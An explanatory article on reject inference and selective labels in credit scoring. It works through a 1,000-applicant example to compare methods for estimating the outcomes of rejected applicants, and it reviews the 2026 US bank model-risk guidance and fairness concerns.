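# Reject Inference and Selective Labels: Checking Credit Models and AI Systems When Outcomes Are Missing

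## Why some outcomes are never seen

A bank that turns down a loan application never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. Banks use statistical models to decide on loans, and they build and check those models with repayment records that cover only the people they lent to. Lenders have faced this problem for about eighty years. They use the term *reject inference* for methods of estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid, for use in building or checking a credit model. Statisticians have a broader term, *selective labels*, for data that include outcomes only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Such data arise in many settings where somebody acts on a forecast, such as when a judge detains a defendant, a payment company blocks a card transaction it suspects of fraud, or an AI assistant declines a request.

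### What a scorecard does

A scorecard is a model that scores an applicant's risk of default from characteristics such as income, existing debts and past late payments. The lender picks a cut-off, accepts most applicants above it and declines most of those below. According to *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, scorecards had existed for more than fifty years by then, and banks used them for all forms of retail credit, from credit cards to home mortgages and small business loans.

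To build a scorecard, a lender takes people who applied two or three years earlier and received loans, marks each one as good (repaid) or bad (defaulted), and fits an equation that links the characteristics on their applications to the result. The lender has to wait because, as the OCC noted, a borrower's quality can take 18 to 24 months to show. To check the scorecard, the lender waits again and compares forecast defaults with actual ones. The lender never sees an outcome for rejected applicants, because they have no loan to repay.

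Accepted applicants also differ by design from the full set of applicants, which lenders call the "through-the-door population". Lenders accepted them because an earlier scorecard rated them as low risk. The next scorecard has to score everyone who applies, including people like those rejected under the earlier one.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a lender. Its scorecard puts 500 in a high-score band above the cut-off and 500 in a low-score band below it. Loan officers sometimes overrule the score in either direction. The lender accepts 450 people in the high band, of whom 18 default, and 150 in the low band, of whom 30 default.

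| | Applicants | Accepted | Defaults seen | Bad rate among accepted | Rejected | Possible bad rate, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High band | 500 | 450 | 18 | 4% | 50 | 3.6% to 13.6% |
| Low band | 500 | 150 | 30 | 20% | 350 | 6% to 76% |
| Both | 1,000 | 600 | 48 | 8% | 400 | 4.8% to 44.8% |

Among the 600 accepted applicants, 48 defaulted, so the bad rate, the share of borrowers who default, is 8%. The repayment data give only a range for the bad rate the lender would have had if it had accepted all 1,000 applicants. If all 400 rejected people would have repaid, there would have been 48 defaults, or 4.8% of 1,000. If all 400 would have defaulted, there would have been 448, or 44.8%. Statisticians call the two ends of this range *worst-case bounds*, and find them by assuming first the best and then the worst about every unseen outcome.

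If the lender accepts a share p of its applicants and sees a bad rate b among them, the bad rate for all applicants lies between pb and pb + (1 − p). The width of that range is 1 − p, the share of applicants the lender rejected. Here it is 40 percentage points, and it would be the same with a million applicants, because more data of the same kind reduce the chance error in b but don't change p. A lender can narrow the range only by accepting more people or by assuming something about those it rejected.

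The bounds for the separate bands are more troubling because they allow the high band to be riskier than the low band. Among accepted borrowers, the low band defaults five times as often as the high band, which looks like good evidence that the scorecard sorts people by risk. Yet the bad rate for everyone in the high band could be as much as 13.6%, and for everyone in the low band as little as 6%. For both to be true, all 50 people rejected despite a high score would have to be defaulters, and all 350 rejected with a low score would have to be good payers. Hardly anyone would believe that, but the reason is a view about how lenders choose, which comes from outside the repayment data.

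### When accepted applicants can stand in for rejected ones

Such views differ in what they take to determine whether anyone sees an outcome. Write X for an applicant's recorded characteristics, y for the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and a for the decision (1 if the lender accepted). Outcomes are *missing at random* if

P(a | X, y) = P(a | X),

that is, if two applicants with the same recorded characteristics have the same chance of a loan whether or not they would repay it. The name misleads a little, since the lender need not choose at random at all. It may reject almost everybody with a low score. What follows from the condition is that accepted and rejected applicants with the same characteristics would default at the same rate, so that the lender can use one group's rate for the other.

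Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) describe the simplest case in lending in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, a credit scoring study that draws on micro-lending data. The lender always follows its scorecard and uses no information from outside the recorded data. A lender that has changed scorecards can still qualify if it documented every change and knows exactly how it approved its loans. In the example, suppose that within each band the officers' choices had nothing to do with who would repay. The default rates of 4% and 20% then apply to the rejected applicants too, so 2 of the 50 in the high band and 70 of the 350 in the low band would have defaulted. Adding the 48 defaults that the lender saw gives 120 in 1,000, or 12%. The lender's own figure of 8% is too low by a third because the rejected applicants are mostly in the low band and the accepted ones are mostly in the high band.

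Now suppose a loan officer can overrule the score based on facts that are not in the file. An applicant in the low band explains that his late payments date from a stay in hospital, and she accepts him. Another gives evasive answers about his job, and she declines him. If she judges well, the 150 low-band people who got loans are safer than the 350 who did not, though their files look alike. Outcomes are then *missing not at random*: P(a | X, y) ≠ P(a | X), because the decision still depends on the outcome after accounting for the recorded characteristics. If the 350 would have defaulted at a rate of 40%, there would have been 140 defaults among them instead of the 70 under the earlier assumption, and the bad rate for all applicants would be 19% instead of 12%. The lender sees the same 600 loans and 48 defaults in either case, which is why Kozodoi and colleagues call the two conditions difficult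 to distinguish in practice.

Discretion is only one source of this problem. Kozodoi and colleagues also mention lenders that manually reject anyone with a County Court Judgment (a British court order to pay a debt), even when the applicant's score is good and the scorecard's data do not include the judgment. A new privacy rule or a change of data supplier may also remove a characteristic that an older scorecard used, so that the lender's past decisions depend on information no longer in the file. Early repayment causes a related problem because it shortens the time in which the lender can observe the borrower.

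A separate condition, *overlap*, requires every kind of applicant to have some chance of acceptance, meaning P(a = 1 | X) > 0 for every X that occurs among applicants. The example satisfies overlap at the level of the bands, which have acceptance rates of 90% and 30%. If the lender had declined the whole low band, it would have no low-band borrowers whose outcomes it could use to estimate those of declined applicants, and the bounds for that band would run from 0% to 100%.

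Fixing one of these problems can expose the other. If the lender adds court judgments to its files, the reason for rejections based on them is now on record, which removes one cause of outcomes missing not at random. But if the officers rejected every applicant with a judgment, the lender has no accepted borrowers of that kind. Giving extra weight to some accepted borrowers does not help in such regions, which Kozodoi and colleagues describe as "populated by rejects only", because there are none to weight.

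The harm from missing outcomes depends on the task, and for building a scorecard it may be modest. Logistic regression, a standard method that estimates the chance of default for each set of characteristics, needs no correction when outcomes are missing at random, because the accepted applicants are then a fair sample of all applicants with the same characteristics. Kozodoi and colleagues found that correcting too aggressively for the bias made predictions less accurate, because the correction adds noise. When outcomes are missing not at random, however, the fitted equation itself can be wrong.

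Checks of a scorecard are unreliable in both cases, because performance measures are averages over people and the accepted applicants don't represent all applicants. If outcomes in the example are missing at random, 4% and 20% are correct for the two bands, but 8% is still wrong for the 1,000 applicants. The same problem affects measures of how well a scorecard separates good borrowers from bad. Kozodoi and colleagues say that a test on applicants whom an earlier model rated as the least risky will overestimate performance. Lenders have several ways of filling in the missing outcomes, but all of them rely on assuming that outcomes are missing at random or on guessing how far the truth departs from that assumption.

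### Decisions that hide an outcome and decisions that change it

When a lender refuses a loan, no one sees whether the applicant would have repaid it. Other decisions change the outcome that is recorded. Suppose hospital software warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The doctors give antibiotics and the patient recovers. The warning then looks like a false alarm in the records, even though it may well have been right and the patient may have recovered because the doctors acted on it.

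The working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that introducing a predictive system amounts to a change of policy, because it changes what staff do and therefore what happens to people. The size of the effect depends on whether staff respond. Some sepsis warning systems have increased treatment. But an outside test of one widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model, found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, and Liu and colleagues note that so many alerts can wear out the staff who receive them. If doctors ignore the alerts, the recorded outcomes are the ones the software was designed to forecast.

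A changed outcome is harder to notice than a hidden one. An analyst at the lender can see that 400 applicants have no repayment history. An analyst at the hospital sees an outcome for every patient, and unless she knows which patients were treated because of an alert, she will count the successful treatments as false alarms. Worst-case bounds still work, but she first has to mark those patients' outcomes as missing, because she wants to know how they would have fared without the treatment.

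Some decisions can both hide outcomes and change them. Before trial, American judges can release a defendant, with or without conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or order detention. Many consult tools that forecast whether the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. If the judge orders detention, no one sees what the defendant would have done if released. Supervision leaves the outcome visible but may change the defendant's behaviour. Lending decisions can also change outcomes, though to a lesser extent. Banks also use scores to set interest rates and credit limits, and a higher rate can itself make a loan harder to repay.

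### What bank supervisors ask for

American bank supervisors expect lenders to compare forecasts with results. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on model risk, the financial harm that can follow from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The agencies divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. They define outcomes analysis as work that "compares model outputs to corresponding real-world outcomes", and a bank's approach to it depends on the model's objectives, its methodology and "data availability".

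In the example of 1,000 applicants, if the scorecard forecast bad rates of 4% and 20% for the two bands, these would exactly match the rates on the lender's 600 loans, and its outcomes analysis would be done. The other 400 applicants have no outcomes to compare, and a bank that may fit its approach to the available data has no evident duty to go further. The agencies do not mention rejected applicants, but a careful validator could still record the gap, since they want validation to identify a model's limitations and count data constraints among the sources of risk.

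They do say that when a model relies substantially on expert judgment, quantitative outcomes analysis helps to evaluate that judgment. A lender's guess at how its rejected applicants would have repaid is often such a judgment, but outcomes analysis cannot evaluate it unless the lender later lends to some of them.

The guidance does not bind banks. The Federal Reserve describes it as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and says that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, though the agencies may still act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices.

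The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that issued the same guidance, also rescinded the agency's 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, including its appendix, which did cover rejected applicants. In the appendix, the OCC asked banks for reports on how scores were distributed among approvals and denials. It told examiners that they might compare denied applicants from groups protected by fair-lending law with approved applicants who had similar scores. It also defined two override rates. The high-side rate is the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank declined, which in the example is 50 of 500, or 10%. The low-side rate is the share below the cut-off whom it approved, here 150 of 500, or 30%.

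The OCC had a category of "informational" overrides, which rest on facts that the model lacks, such as large deposits at the bank. These overrides can leave outcomes missing not at random. The OCC wanted banks to measure how overrides performed, but a bank can do this only for the 150 low-band loans, not for the 50 high-band refusals. The appendix does not mention this difference or address how denied applicants would have repaid. The OCC also required that the people used to develop a model resemble the bank's "current customers", who are again the accepted group.

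In April 2026 the OCC withdrew a bulletin's instructions for counting and tracking refusals that went against the score. The bulletin had never contained a rule on reject inference. The law firm Orrick compared the old and new texts in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) and found that the detailed discussion of override analysis in the 2011 guidance had also been removed.

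The agencies left generative AI (models that produce text and other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) outside the April guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They promised to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still a plan on 12 June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's review of the regulatory background dated 16 November, covers the April guidance and a framework that state supervisors published in September but does not mention the request, which suggests that the agencies had not issued it by then. The FDIC did publish a request that touches on AI, but it concerns examinations of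 banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

The OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework on 4 November that is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems and covers credit decisions among other uses. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it creates no enforceable standards, and it suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Steptoe highlights the framework's point that validating once may not be enough for systems whose outputs vary from run to run or whose behaviour changes with each update. Repeated validation is hard in lending because a bank that lets such a system turn down applicants has the same 400 blanks as the lender with a scorecard. If the vendor also updates the system every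 few months, the bank will be running a different version long before its loans have turned out good or bad.

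## How lenders assign outcomes to rejected applicants

Suppose the lender with 1,000 applicants wants to replace its scorecard. It can fit the new one to only the 600 people who got loans. If it uses reject inference, it either assigns outcomes to the 400 rejected applicants or gives the accepted applicants more weight to make up for them, and then fits the scorecard again.

Each method relies on an assumption about the rejected applicants. The table applies the common methods to the example, using the score band as the only characteristic.

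| Method | What the analyst believes about rejected applicants | Bad among the 400 rejected | Bad rate, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all bad | Every one would have defaulted | 400 | 44.8% |
| Hard cut-off at 10% | Those with a forecast risk above 10% would have defaulted, and no others | 350 | 39.8% |
| Hard cut-off at 50% | Those with a forecast risk above 50% would have defaulted, and no others | 0 | 4.8% |
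| Extrapolation | They would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with the same characteristics | 72 | 12% |
| Fuzzy augmentation, weighted by forecast risk | The same as for extrapolation | 72 | 12% |
| Fuzzy augmentation, weighted by chance of rejection | Their chance of default equals their chance of rejection | 250 | 29.8% |
| Reweighting by score band | They would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants in the same band | 72 | 12% |
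| Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 | They would have defaulted 1.5 times as often as accepted applicants in the same band | 108 | 15.6% |

The answers run from 4.8% to 44.8%, which are the worst-case bounds, and the lender's data are identical in every row.

### Labelling applicants one by one

The crudest method is to label all rejected applicants bad. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, mention it as an option for lenders who are very confident in their past decisions, but don't recommend it. In the example, it would put the low band's bad rate at 76%. The new scorecard would largely copy the old one, because every past rejection would count as correct.

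In extrapolation, the analyst fits a model to the accepted applicants and uses it to forecast the risk of the rejected ones. In the example, the model forecasts default rates of 4% for the high band and 20% for the low band. This gives 72 defaults among the 400 rejected applicants and an overall default rate of 12%, which is correct if outcomes are missing at random. The model must also hold for kinds of applicants who are rare or absent among the borrowers.

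Most ways of fitting a scorecard need each person to be labelled good or bad, so a forecast of 20% has to be converted into a label. Crook and Banasik (2002), in *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?*, describe a version of extrapolation in which the analyst picks a cut-off probability, marks every rejected applicant above it as bad and the rest as good, and fits a new model to everyone. Lenders also call this hard cut-off augmentation. With a cut-off of 10%, all 350 rejected low-band applicants are marked bad. With a cut-off of 50%, which gives each person the more likely outcome, none of them are, because even low-band applicants usually repay. A lender with many score levels could choose a cut-off that marks exactly 72 people as bad, which would match the forecast total, but the new model would still be fitted as if those 72 were certain to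 default and the other 328 were certain to repay.

Some analysts repeat the step, a method called iterative reclassification. They label the rejected applicants, refit the model, and relabel them with the new model until the labels stop changing. *Reject inference applied to logistic regression for credit scoring* (Joanes, 1993) adapted the method to logistic regression. In the example, the first refit changes no labels. With a cut-off of 10%, the refitted model gives the low band a bad rate of 76%, so its rejected applicants stay bad, and with a cut-off of 50%, it gives a rate of 6%, so they stay good. Both sets of labels are stable, so stability is no evidence for either. *Reject Inference Methods in Credit Scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) showed that the method biases a logistic regression. *Reject Inference*, an online account that Ehrhardt drew from his doctoral thesis,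 adds that the forecasts end up closer to 0 and 1 than the true probabilities, and that a larger sample does not fix this.

Fuzzy augmentation avoids the forced choice by entering each rejected applicant twice, once as good and once as bad, with weights that add up to one. In the version that Ehrhardt analyses in *Reject Inference*, the weights come from the model fitted to accepted applicants, so a rejected low-band applicant counts as 0.8 of a good borrower and 0.2 of a bad one. The total is 72 again. Ribeiro and Raimundo describe a method of the same name in which the good copy gets the applicant's estimated chance of acceptance and the bad copy gets the chance of rejection. The lender accepted 30% of the low band, so each person it rejected there counts as 0.7 of a bad borrower, and the total comes to 250. The 70% rejection rate gives little reason to expect 70% of these people to default,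 when 20% of the band's accepted borrowers defaulted. Anyone who finds "fuzzy augmentation" in a bank's model documents needs to check which weights the bank used.

### Making accepted applicants count for more

Crook and Banasik describe reweighting, also called augmentation, as perhaps the most frequently used form of reject inference. The analyst fits a model of the lender's past accept and reject decisions, then sorts all applicants into bands by that model's score. If a band contains A accepted and R rejected applicants, each accepted applicant gets a weight of (R + A) / A. This is a simple form of inverse propensity weighting, which weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of being observed.

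In the example, each accepted high-band applicant counts as 500/450, or 1.11 people, and each accepted low-band applicant counts as 500/150, or 3.33. The 18 high-band defaults become 20 and the 30 low-band defaults become 100, again giving 120 defaults in 1,000 applicants. The analyst doesn't invent any outcomes but still has to assume, as in extrapolation, that accepted and rejected applicants in the same band default equally often.

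Weighting also requires overlap, meaning that the lender must have accepted some applicants similar to those it rejected. *Reject Inference* gives the example of a lender that never finances people without jobs, which leaves no accepted applicants without jobs to weight.

Reweighting also goes wrong when the new scorecard lacks a characteristic that the old one used, a criticism that Crook and Banasik attribute to the statisticians David Hand and William Henley. In that case, outcomes are missing not at random, and giving more weight to the accepted applicants magnifies the error.

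### Parcelling and the analyst's factor

Parcelling accounts for loan officers rejecting people for reasons that aren't recorded. The analyst fits a model to the accepted applicants, sorts all applicants into bands by predicted risk, and calculates the bad rate among the accepted applicants in each band. She multiplies that rate by a factor to get a bad rate for the band's rejected applicants, randomly labels them good or bad at that rate, and fits the scorecard to all applicants. Ribeiro and Raimundo call the multiplier a "prejudice factor", and Ehrhardt calls it a "prudence factor".

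With a factor of 1.5, the rates for rejected applicants in the example are 6% and 30%. That gives 3 defaults among the 50 in the high band and 105 among the 350 in the low band, for a total of 108. Adding the 48 known defaults makes 156, or 15.6% of all applicants. The new scorecard would put the low band's bad rate at 27% instead of 20%.

For any factor k that keeps the rates below 100%, the bad rate for all applicants is (48 + 72k) / 1,000. A factor of 1 gives 12% and a factor of 2 gives 19.2%. Every value of k fits the repayment records equally well, because k applies only to people who have none. More generally, Ehrhardt and colleagues point out that nobody can test whether outcomes are missing at random without seeing outcomes for people who got no loan. The factor of 1.5 is therefore the analyst's opinion of how good the officers were at spotting bad risks.

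Some lenders limit that opinion with rules of thumb. *An Empirical Survey of Reject Inference Techniques* (Etimova, Gregory and Marcheva, 2013), a set of slides from the credit bureau Experian, includes a tersely worded rule. It most likely means that the odds of a good outcome among accepted applicants must be three to six times the odds inferred for rejected ones. In the example, the accepted odds are 552 to 48, or 11.5 to 1, so the rule would allow between 83 and 137 bad outcomes among the 400 rejected applicants, and an overall bad rate between 13.1% and 18.5%. The factor of 1.5 gives results within these limits, but plain extrapolation does not. The slides give no evidence for the three-to-six range.

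The factor also doesn't have to be greater than 1. Ehrhardt and colleagues note that some people in the group without loans were accepted but took a better offer elsewhere, which is little reason to consider them bad risks. They doubt that this kind of assumption carries over from one lender to another.

### Records from other lenders

Credit bureaus collect repayment records from many lenders, so in some countries a lender can check whether the people it rejected borrowed elsewhere and how they repaid. Etimova and colleagues at Experian did this for about 30,000 personal loan applications and about 100,000 credit card applications from 2009. The lenders had rejected 35% of the loan applications and 55% of the card applications. For the rejected applicants, the analysts looked for accounts opened elsewhere and credit searches by other lenders within three months of the application.

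The analysts found an account elsewhere for only 11% to 17% of the rejected applicants. Between 10% and 15% of all rejected applicants had opened an account and kept up with it reasonably well over the next 12 months, so the analysts labelled them good. Another 1% to 2% had fallen seriously behind and were labelled bad. The analysts also labelled bad the 33% to 44% who had credit searches on file but no new account. The remaining 45% to 50% had neither.

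These shares would split the 400 rejected applicants in the example into 40 to 60 good payers, 4 to 8 people with real arrears, 132 to 176 people labelled bad because they had no new account, and 180 to 200 unknowns. More than nine in ten of the bad labels would belong to people with no new loan to repay. For them, the method is equivalent to labelling every rejected applicant bad, because the label reflects only another lender's refusal or their own decision not to borrow. Etimova and colleagues wondered whether this was too harsh. The people who got loans elsewhere also had to pass another lender's checks, so they are probably safer than the rest.

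To test the results, the Experian analysts hid the outcomes of the 5% to 10% of accepted applicants closest to the cut-off, treated them as rejected, and then compared forecasts with the actual outcomes. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a score that sorts good borrowers from bad no better than chance and 100 for a perfect one. On the hidden personal loans, a scorecard fitted to accepted applicants alone reached 23, and one that used bureau records reached 33. On the hidden credit cards, the scorecard fitted to accepted applicants alone reached 33, and the one that used bureau records reached 26. The bureau method did best on applicants who had actually been rejected for both products, but the analysts tested it there against the same bureau labels they had used to build it.

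### What the files of rejected applicants can add

Hand and Henley (1993), in *Can reject inference ever work?*, grouped the methods by whether they use a model of the accepted applicants, the distribution of the rejected applicants' characteristics, or supplementary information from other sources. They concluded that the distribution of the rejected applicants' characteristics cannot help without additional assumptions. Their argument applies to any method that is supposed to improve a scorecard just by using more of the lender's files.

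The reasoning starts from the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under a given model. Let θ stand for the numbers that link characteristics to default (the thing a scorecard estimates) and φ for the numbers that describe how the lender accepts people. If outcomes are missing at random, the likelihood is

∏ P(yᵢ | Xᵢ; θ) over accepted applicants × ∏ P(aᵢ | Xᵢ; φ) over all applicants.

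The rejected applicants appear only in the product on the right, which does not contain θ. As long as θ and φ are separate quantities, including these applicants does not change the value of θ that best fits the data. If the lender had turned down 3,500 low-band people instead of 350, it would have learned more about its own refusals, but its best estimate of default in the low band would still be 30 out of 150. Henley (1995), in the doctoral thesis *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*, concluded that a lender cannot use rejected applicants' files to improve on the scorecard it gets from accepted applicants, "except by chance" or by bringing in extra information.

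This result concerns the link between characteristics and default. Lenders still need the rejected applicants' files to estimate the bad rate of everyone who applied, since the step from 8% to 12% depends on them. Henley treats this estimate as a separate reason for reject inference, and a lender that plans to accept more people needs it.

Henley also explored assuming one distribution of characteristics for good payers and another for bad payers. If incomes follow one bell curve among good payers and a different one among bad payers, for example, an analyst can use the incomes of rejected applicants to help estimate how many of them are good payers. The estimate is only as reliable as the assumed curves. Selection models instead make an assumption about how the lender's unrecorded reasons for accepting or rejecting applicants relate to default.

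Real information about rejected applicants is better than assumptions about them. Henley, who worked with data from the Littlewoods mail order company, considered a sample of people from the rejected region whose true outcomes the lender knew. He also proposed "foresight" data, such as a county court judgment against someone after the lender had rejected them. A lender can't use later judgments to score new applicants, but it can use them to label past ones.

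### Why logistic regression may need no repair

Logistic regression needs no correction when outcomes are missing at random because it does not model how common each set of characteristics is. In the example, accepted applicants have odds of 18 to 432, or 1 to 24, in the high band and 30 to 120, or 1 to 4, in the low band, so the fitted odds are six times higher in the low band. Adding the rejected applicants by extrapolation changes the counts to 20 against 480 and 100 against 400, which leaves the odds the same. Reweighting and fuzzy augmentation with forecast weights give the same result. Parcelling with a factor of 1.5 changes the odds to 21 to 479 and 135 to 365, and that factor alone raises the ratio from 6 to about 8.4.

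The equation must also be correctly specified, meaning that risk varies with the characteristics as the equation assumes. With two bands and a separate estimate for each, the equation can't be wrong in this way. Suppose instead that there are three evenly spaced bands, with bad rates of 2% in the top band and 4% in the middle one, and that the lender accepted nobody in the lowest. Logistic regression would normally extend a straight line on the log-odds scale, forecasting a bad rate of about 7.8% for the lowest band. If the true rate is 20%, the lender has no repayment records from that band to reveal the error.

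Reweighting can help when the equation has the wrong shape, because it gives the best straight-line fit to the whole population. But the analyst has to estimate the weights, and errors in them may cancel the gain. Other kinds of model may need correction even when outcomes are missing at random. Ehrhardt and colleagues warn that leaving out people without loans may bias methods such as decision trees, which depend on how common each kind of applicant is. Even a correct logistic regression can lead to bad decisions if the lender takes its cut-off from accepted applicants. Crook and Banasik point out that a cut-off chosen to make forecast and actual defaults agree among borrowers may be wrong for applicants as a whole.

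Practitioners reply that a lender knows more than its files contain. FICO, which sells credit scores, argues in *New technique for reject inference enables better, easier reconstruction* that past decisions are evidence. Its "dual score" method draws on "the historical pattern of reasonable accept and reject decisions" by combining a model of whether the lender would accept someone with a model of whether an accepted person would repay. The argument depends on those decisions having been reasonable. If past refusals were well judged, a refusal is a sign of risk beyond what the recorded characteristics show. This is the kind of assumption that Hand and Henley said the lender needs, so FICO's argument is consistent with their result, but whether the assumption is true depends on the lender. Ribeiro and Raimundo cite a practitioner's handbook, which advises that reject inference is of little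 use when past decisions were close to random, or when the lender was so confident that it accepted almost everyone.

The Experian slides give some support to the practitioners' side. In their version of extrapolation, the analyst can adjust the forecasts by hand to match business expectations, which brings it close to parcelling. On the hidden accepted applicants, it raised the Gini coefficient from 23 to 27 for personal loans and from 33 to 34 for credit cards. These gains are modest, and Experian sells this kind of work. The test also used people just above a cut-off, who differ less from the lender's other borrowers than most rejected applicants do. Etimova and colleagues list "subjective" among the method's disadvantages. Tom (2023), in *Reject Inference Fallacies*, sides with Hand and Henley. He writes that inferring outcomes from a model of approved applicants adds no new information,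 but that such a model already extrapolates "quite well" to rejected ones.

### What happened at Crédit Agricole

Ehrhardt and colleagues identified the missing-data model that each common method implies. On this view, leaving out rejected applicants is also a reject inference method. It is valid if outcomes are missing at random and the equation is correctly specified, so a lender that uses it makes those assumptions, even if unintentionally.

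Crédit Agricole Consumer Finance, a large European lender, also had an internal method called "twins", which *Reject Inference* describes. The analyst builds a scorecard for repayment from financed applicants and another for acceptance from all applicants, then fits a final scorecard that uses the two scores as its only inputs. Ehrhardt finds that the final scorecard is much the same as the repayment scorecard. FICO's dual score method uses similar components, but its post gives no formula, so it's hard to tell whether the same finding applies.

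In theory, only reweighting and parcelling have a justification of their own. Reweighting addresses a badly specified equation, and parcelling addresses outcomes that are missing not at random. Ordinary data can't be used to determine whether either method beats the plain scorecard, because a fair comparison needs a test sample that includes people the lender would refuse. Ehrhardt and colleagues call it deceptive to infer outcomes for rejected applicants and then measure accuracy against those inferred outcomes, as some studies do.

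*Reject Inference* simulated rejections using a year of loans from three of a lender's portfolios: 180,000 for electronics, 35,000 for sports goods and 28,000 standard loans. The researchers raised the existing scorecard's cut-off step by step, hid the outcomes of everyone who fell below it, and compared the methods by Gini coefficient. The methods performed about equally well. The best one changed with the portfolio and the share of hidden outcomes, but the differences were not statistically significant. All of them deteriorated sharply once the simulated lender accepted fewer than half of the applicants, because few defaults remained to learn from.

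This is good evidence that the methods are interchangeable when a lender follows its score. It is weaker evidence for a lender whose officers overrule the score, because the simulated refusals depended only on the scorecard. Outcomes were therefore missing at random, which left parcelling with nothing to correct. Everyone in the data had also passed the lender's real screening, so it included nobody the lender had actually refused. Ehrhardt and colleagues accept that such experiments are not generally conclusive.

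Ehrhardt says the need for reject inference had long been "a question of personal belief" at the lender. He advises modellers who use logistic regression to work with financed loans only, unless they have substantial information about how rejected applicants repaid or how the lender chose whom to finance. He notes that bureau records of rejected applicants' repayment are not available in France. The other methods take time, and validators may object to their subjective steps.

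### Filtering rejected applicants, and the kickout measure

Recent methods mostly come from machine learning and try to label only the rejected applicants about whom a model can be fairly sure. In *Balancing Performance*, Ribeiro and Raimundo propose one called Confident Inlier Extrapolation, or CI-EX. It uses an outlier detector, a program that flags cases unlike those it was trained on. CI-EX trains the detector separately on good and bad borrowers, and trains a second model to forecast default. In each round, it labels a rejected applicant only if the applicant resembles one of these groups and has one of the most confident forecasts. It then adds the newly labelled applicants to the training data and refits the models before the next round.

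This method still extrapolates, though only over a limited range, so it depends on outcomes being missing at random for the people it labels. As with the 1.5, the analyst has to choose a number, in this case the share of each new batch to label bad. Ribeiro and Raimundo tuned this share by hand to 7% for one dataset and 20% for the other. Their results got worse as they raised it from 7% to 40%.

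They judged the method partly by a measure called kickout, which Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*. The analyst picks borrowers from a test set using a scorecard built without reject inference. She adds rejected applicants to the test set, picks again with a scorecard built with reject inference, and looks at which of the original borrowers have dropped out. If S_B is the number of bad borrowers in the original selection, p their share of it, and K_B and K_G the numbers of bad and good borrowers dropped, then

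kickout = [K_B / p − K_G / (1 − p)] ÷ [S_B / p].

The kickout metric simplifies to the share of bad borrowers that a new scorecard drops from the original selection, minus the share of good borrowers it drops. It ranges from −1, when the scorecard drops every good borrower and keeps every bad one, to 1 for the reverse. Suppose the original selection has 100 borrowers, 8 of them bad, and the new scorecard drops 5 bad and 23 good. The kickout is 5/8 − 23/92, or 0.375.

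The measure has the advantage of needing only known outcomes, but it ignores how the newly accepted applicants perform. If 28 rejected applicants replace those who left, the lender gains only if fewer than 5 of them (about 18%) default. If 10 default, the lender has 13 bad loans instead of 8, but the kickout is still 0.375. Kozodoi and colleagues assume that all bad loans cost the same, that all good loans earn the same, and that rejected applicants default more often than accepted ones. Under these assumptions, dropping a bad borrower is better than dropping a good one, but the whole exchange may still be unprofitable. In their test on a sample of borrowers whom a lender had accepted without scoring, kickout ranked models better than accuracy on accepted applicants did, with a rank correlation of about 0.41 against roughly zero.

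Ribeiro and Raimundo average kickout over acceptance rates from 1% to 100% and call the result the area under the kickout. They tested CI-EX on loans from Lending Club, a US online platform that published data on rejected as well as accepted applicants. CI-EX had the best area under the kickout in most years from 2009 to 2012. On accepted applicants, whose outcomes are known, the plain scorecard usually separated good borrowers from bad slightly better than any reject inference method. The rejected applicants' files had only 9 characteristics, against 151 for accepted ones. The researchers filled in the missing characteristics by copying from similar accepted applicants, which may make the rejected applicants look more like the accepted ones than they were. In a second experiment, on loans from the lender Home Credit, they simulated the refusals, and CI-EX again beat most other methods on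 the area under the kickout.

### Fairness and Regulation B

Ribeiro and Raimundo present CI-EX as a step towards fairer credit, since a scorecard trained on a wider range of people may work better for those outside the usual pool of borrowers. They did not measure results for any such group and leave that to future research.

Reject inference could also do harm. If an earlier scorecard or its loan officers unfairly refused members of some group, that group is overrepresented among rejected applicants, so the analyst's assumptions about those applicants affect it disproportionately. In the example, parcelling raises the low band's bad rate from 20% to 27% without any new defaults. If most of the 350 rejected low-band applicants belong to one ethnic group, the next applicant from that group is more likely to be in this band, which now looks riskier because of a number the analyst chose. Plain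 extrapolation would leave the band's bad rate at 20%, adding no new penalty but keeping any already in the old data.

*Reject Inference: Amplifying Bias or Achieving Fairness in Credit Scoring?*, an Edinburgh conference abstract, addresses this possibility. It describes a plan to compare extrapolation, hard cut-off augmentation, fuzzy augmentation and parcelling on Lending Club data, and to design versions that correct for unfairness, but it reports no results. The abstract refers to the "(inferred) fairness" of the final scorecard. The word "inferred" matters because checking whether a scorecard treats good payers from two groups alike requires knowing who the good payers are, and for rejected applicants the researchers have only the labels that the method itself produced. They also planned a follow-up with a lender's data that include a true sensitive characteristic and rejected applicants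 whose outcomes are missing not at random.

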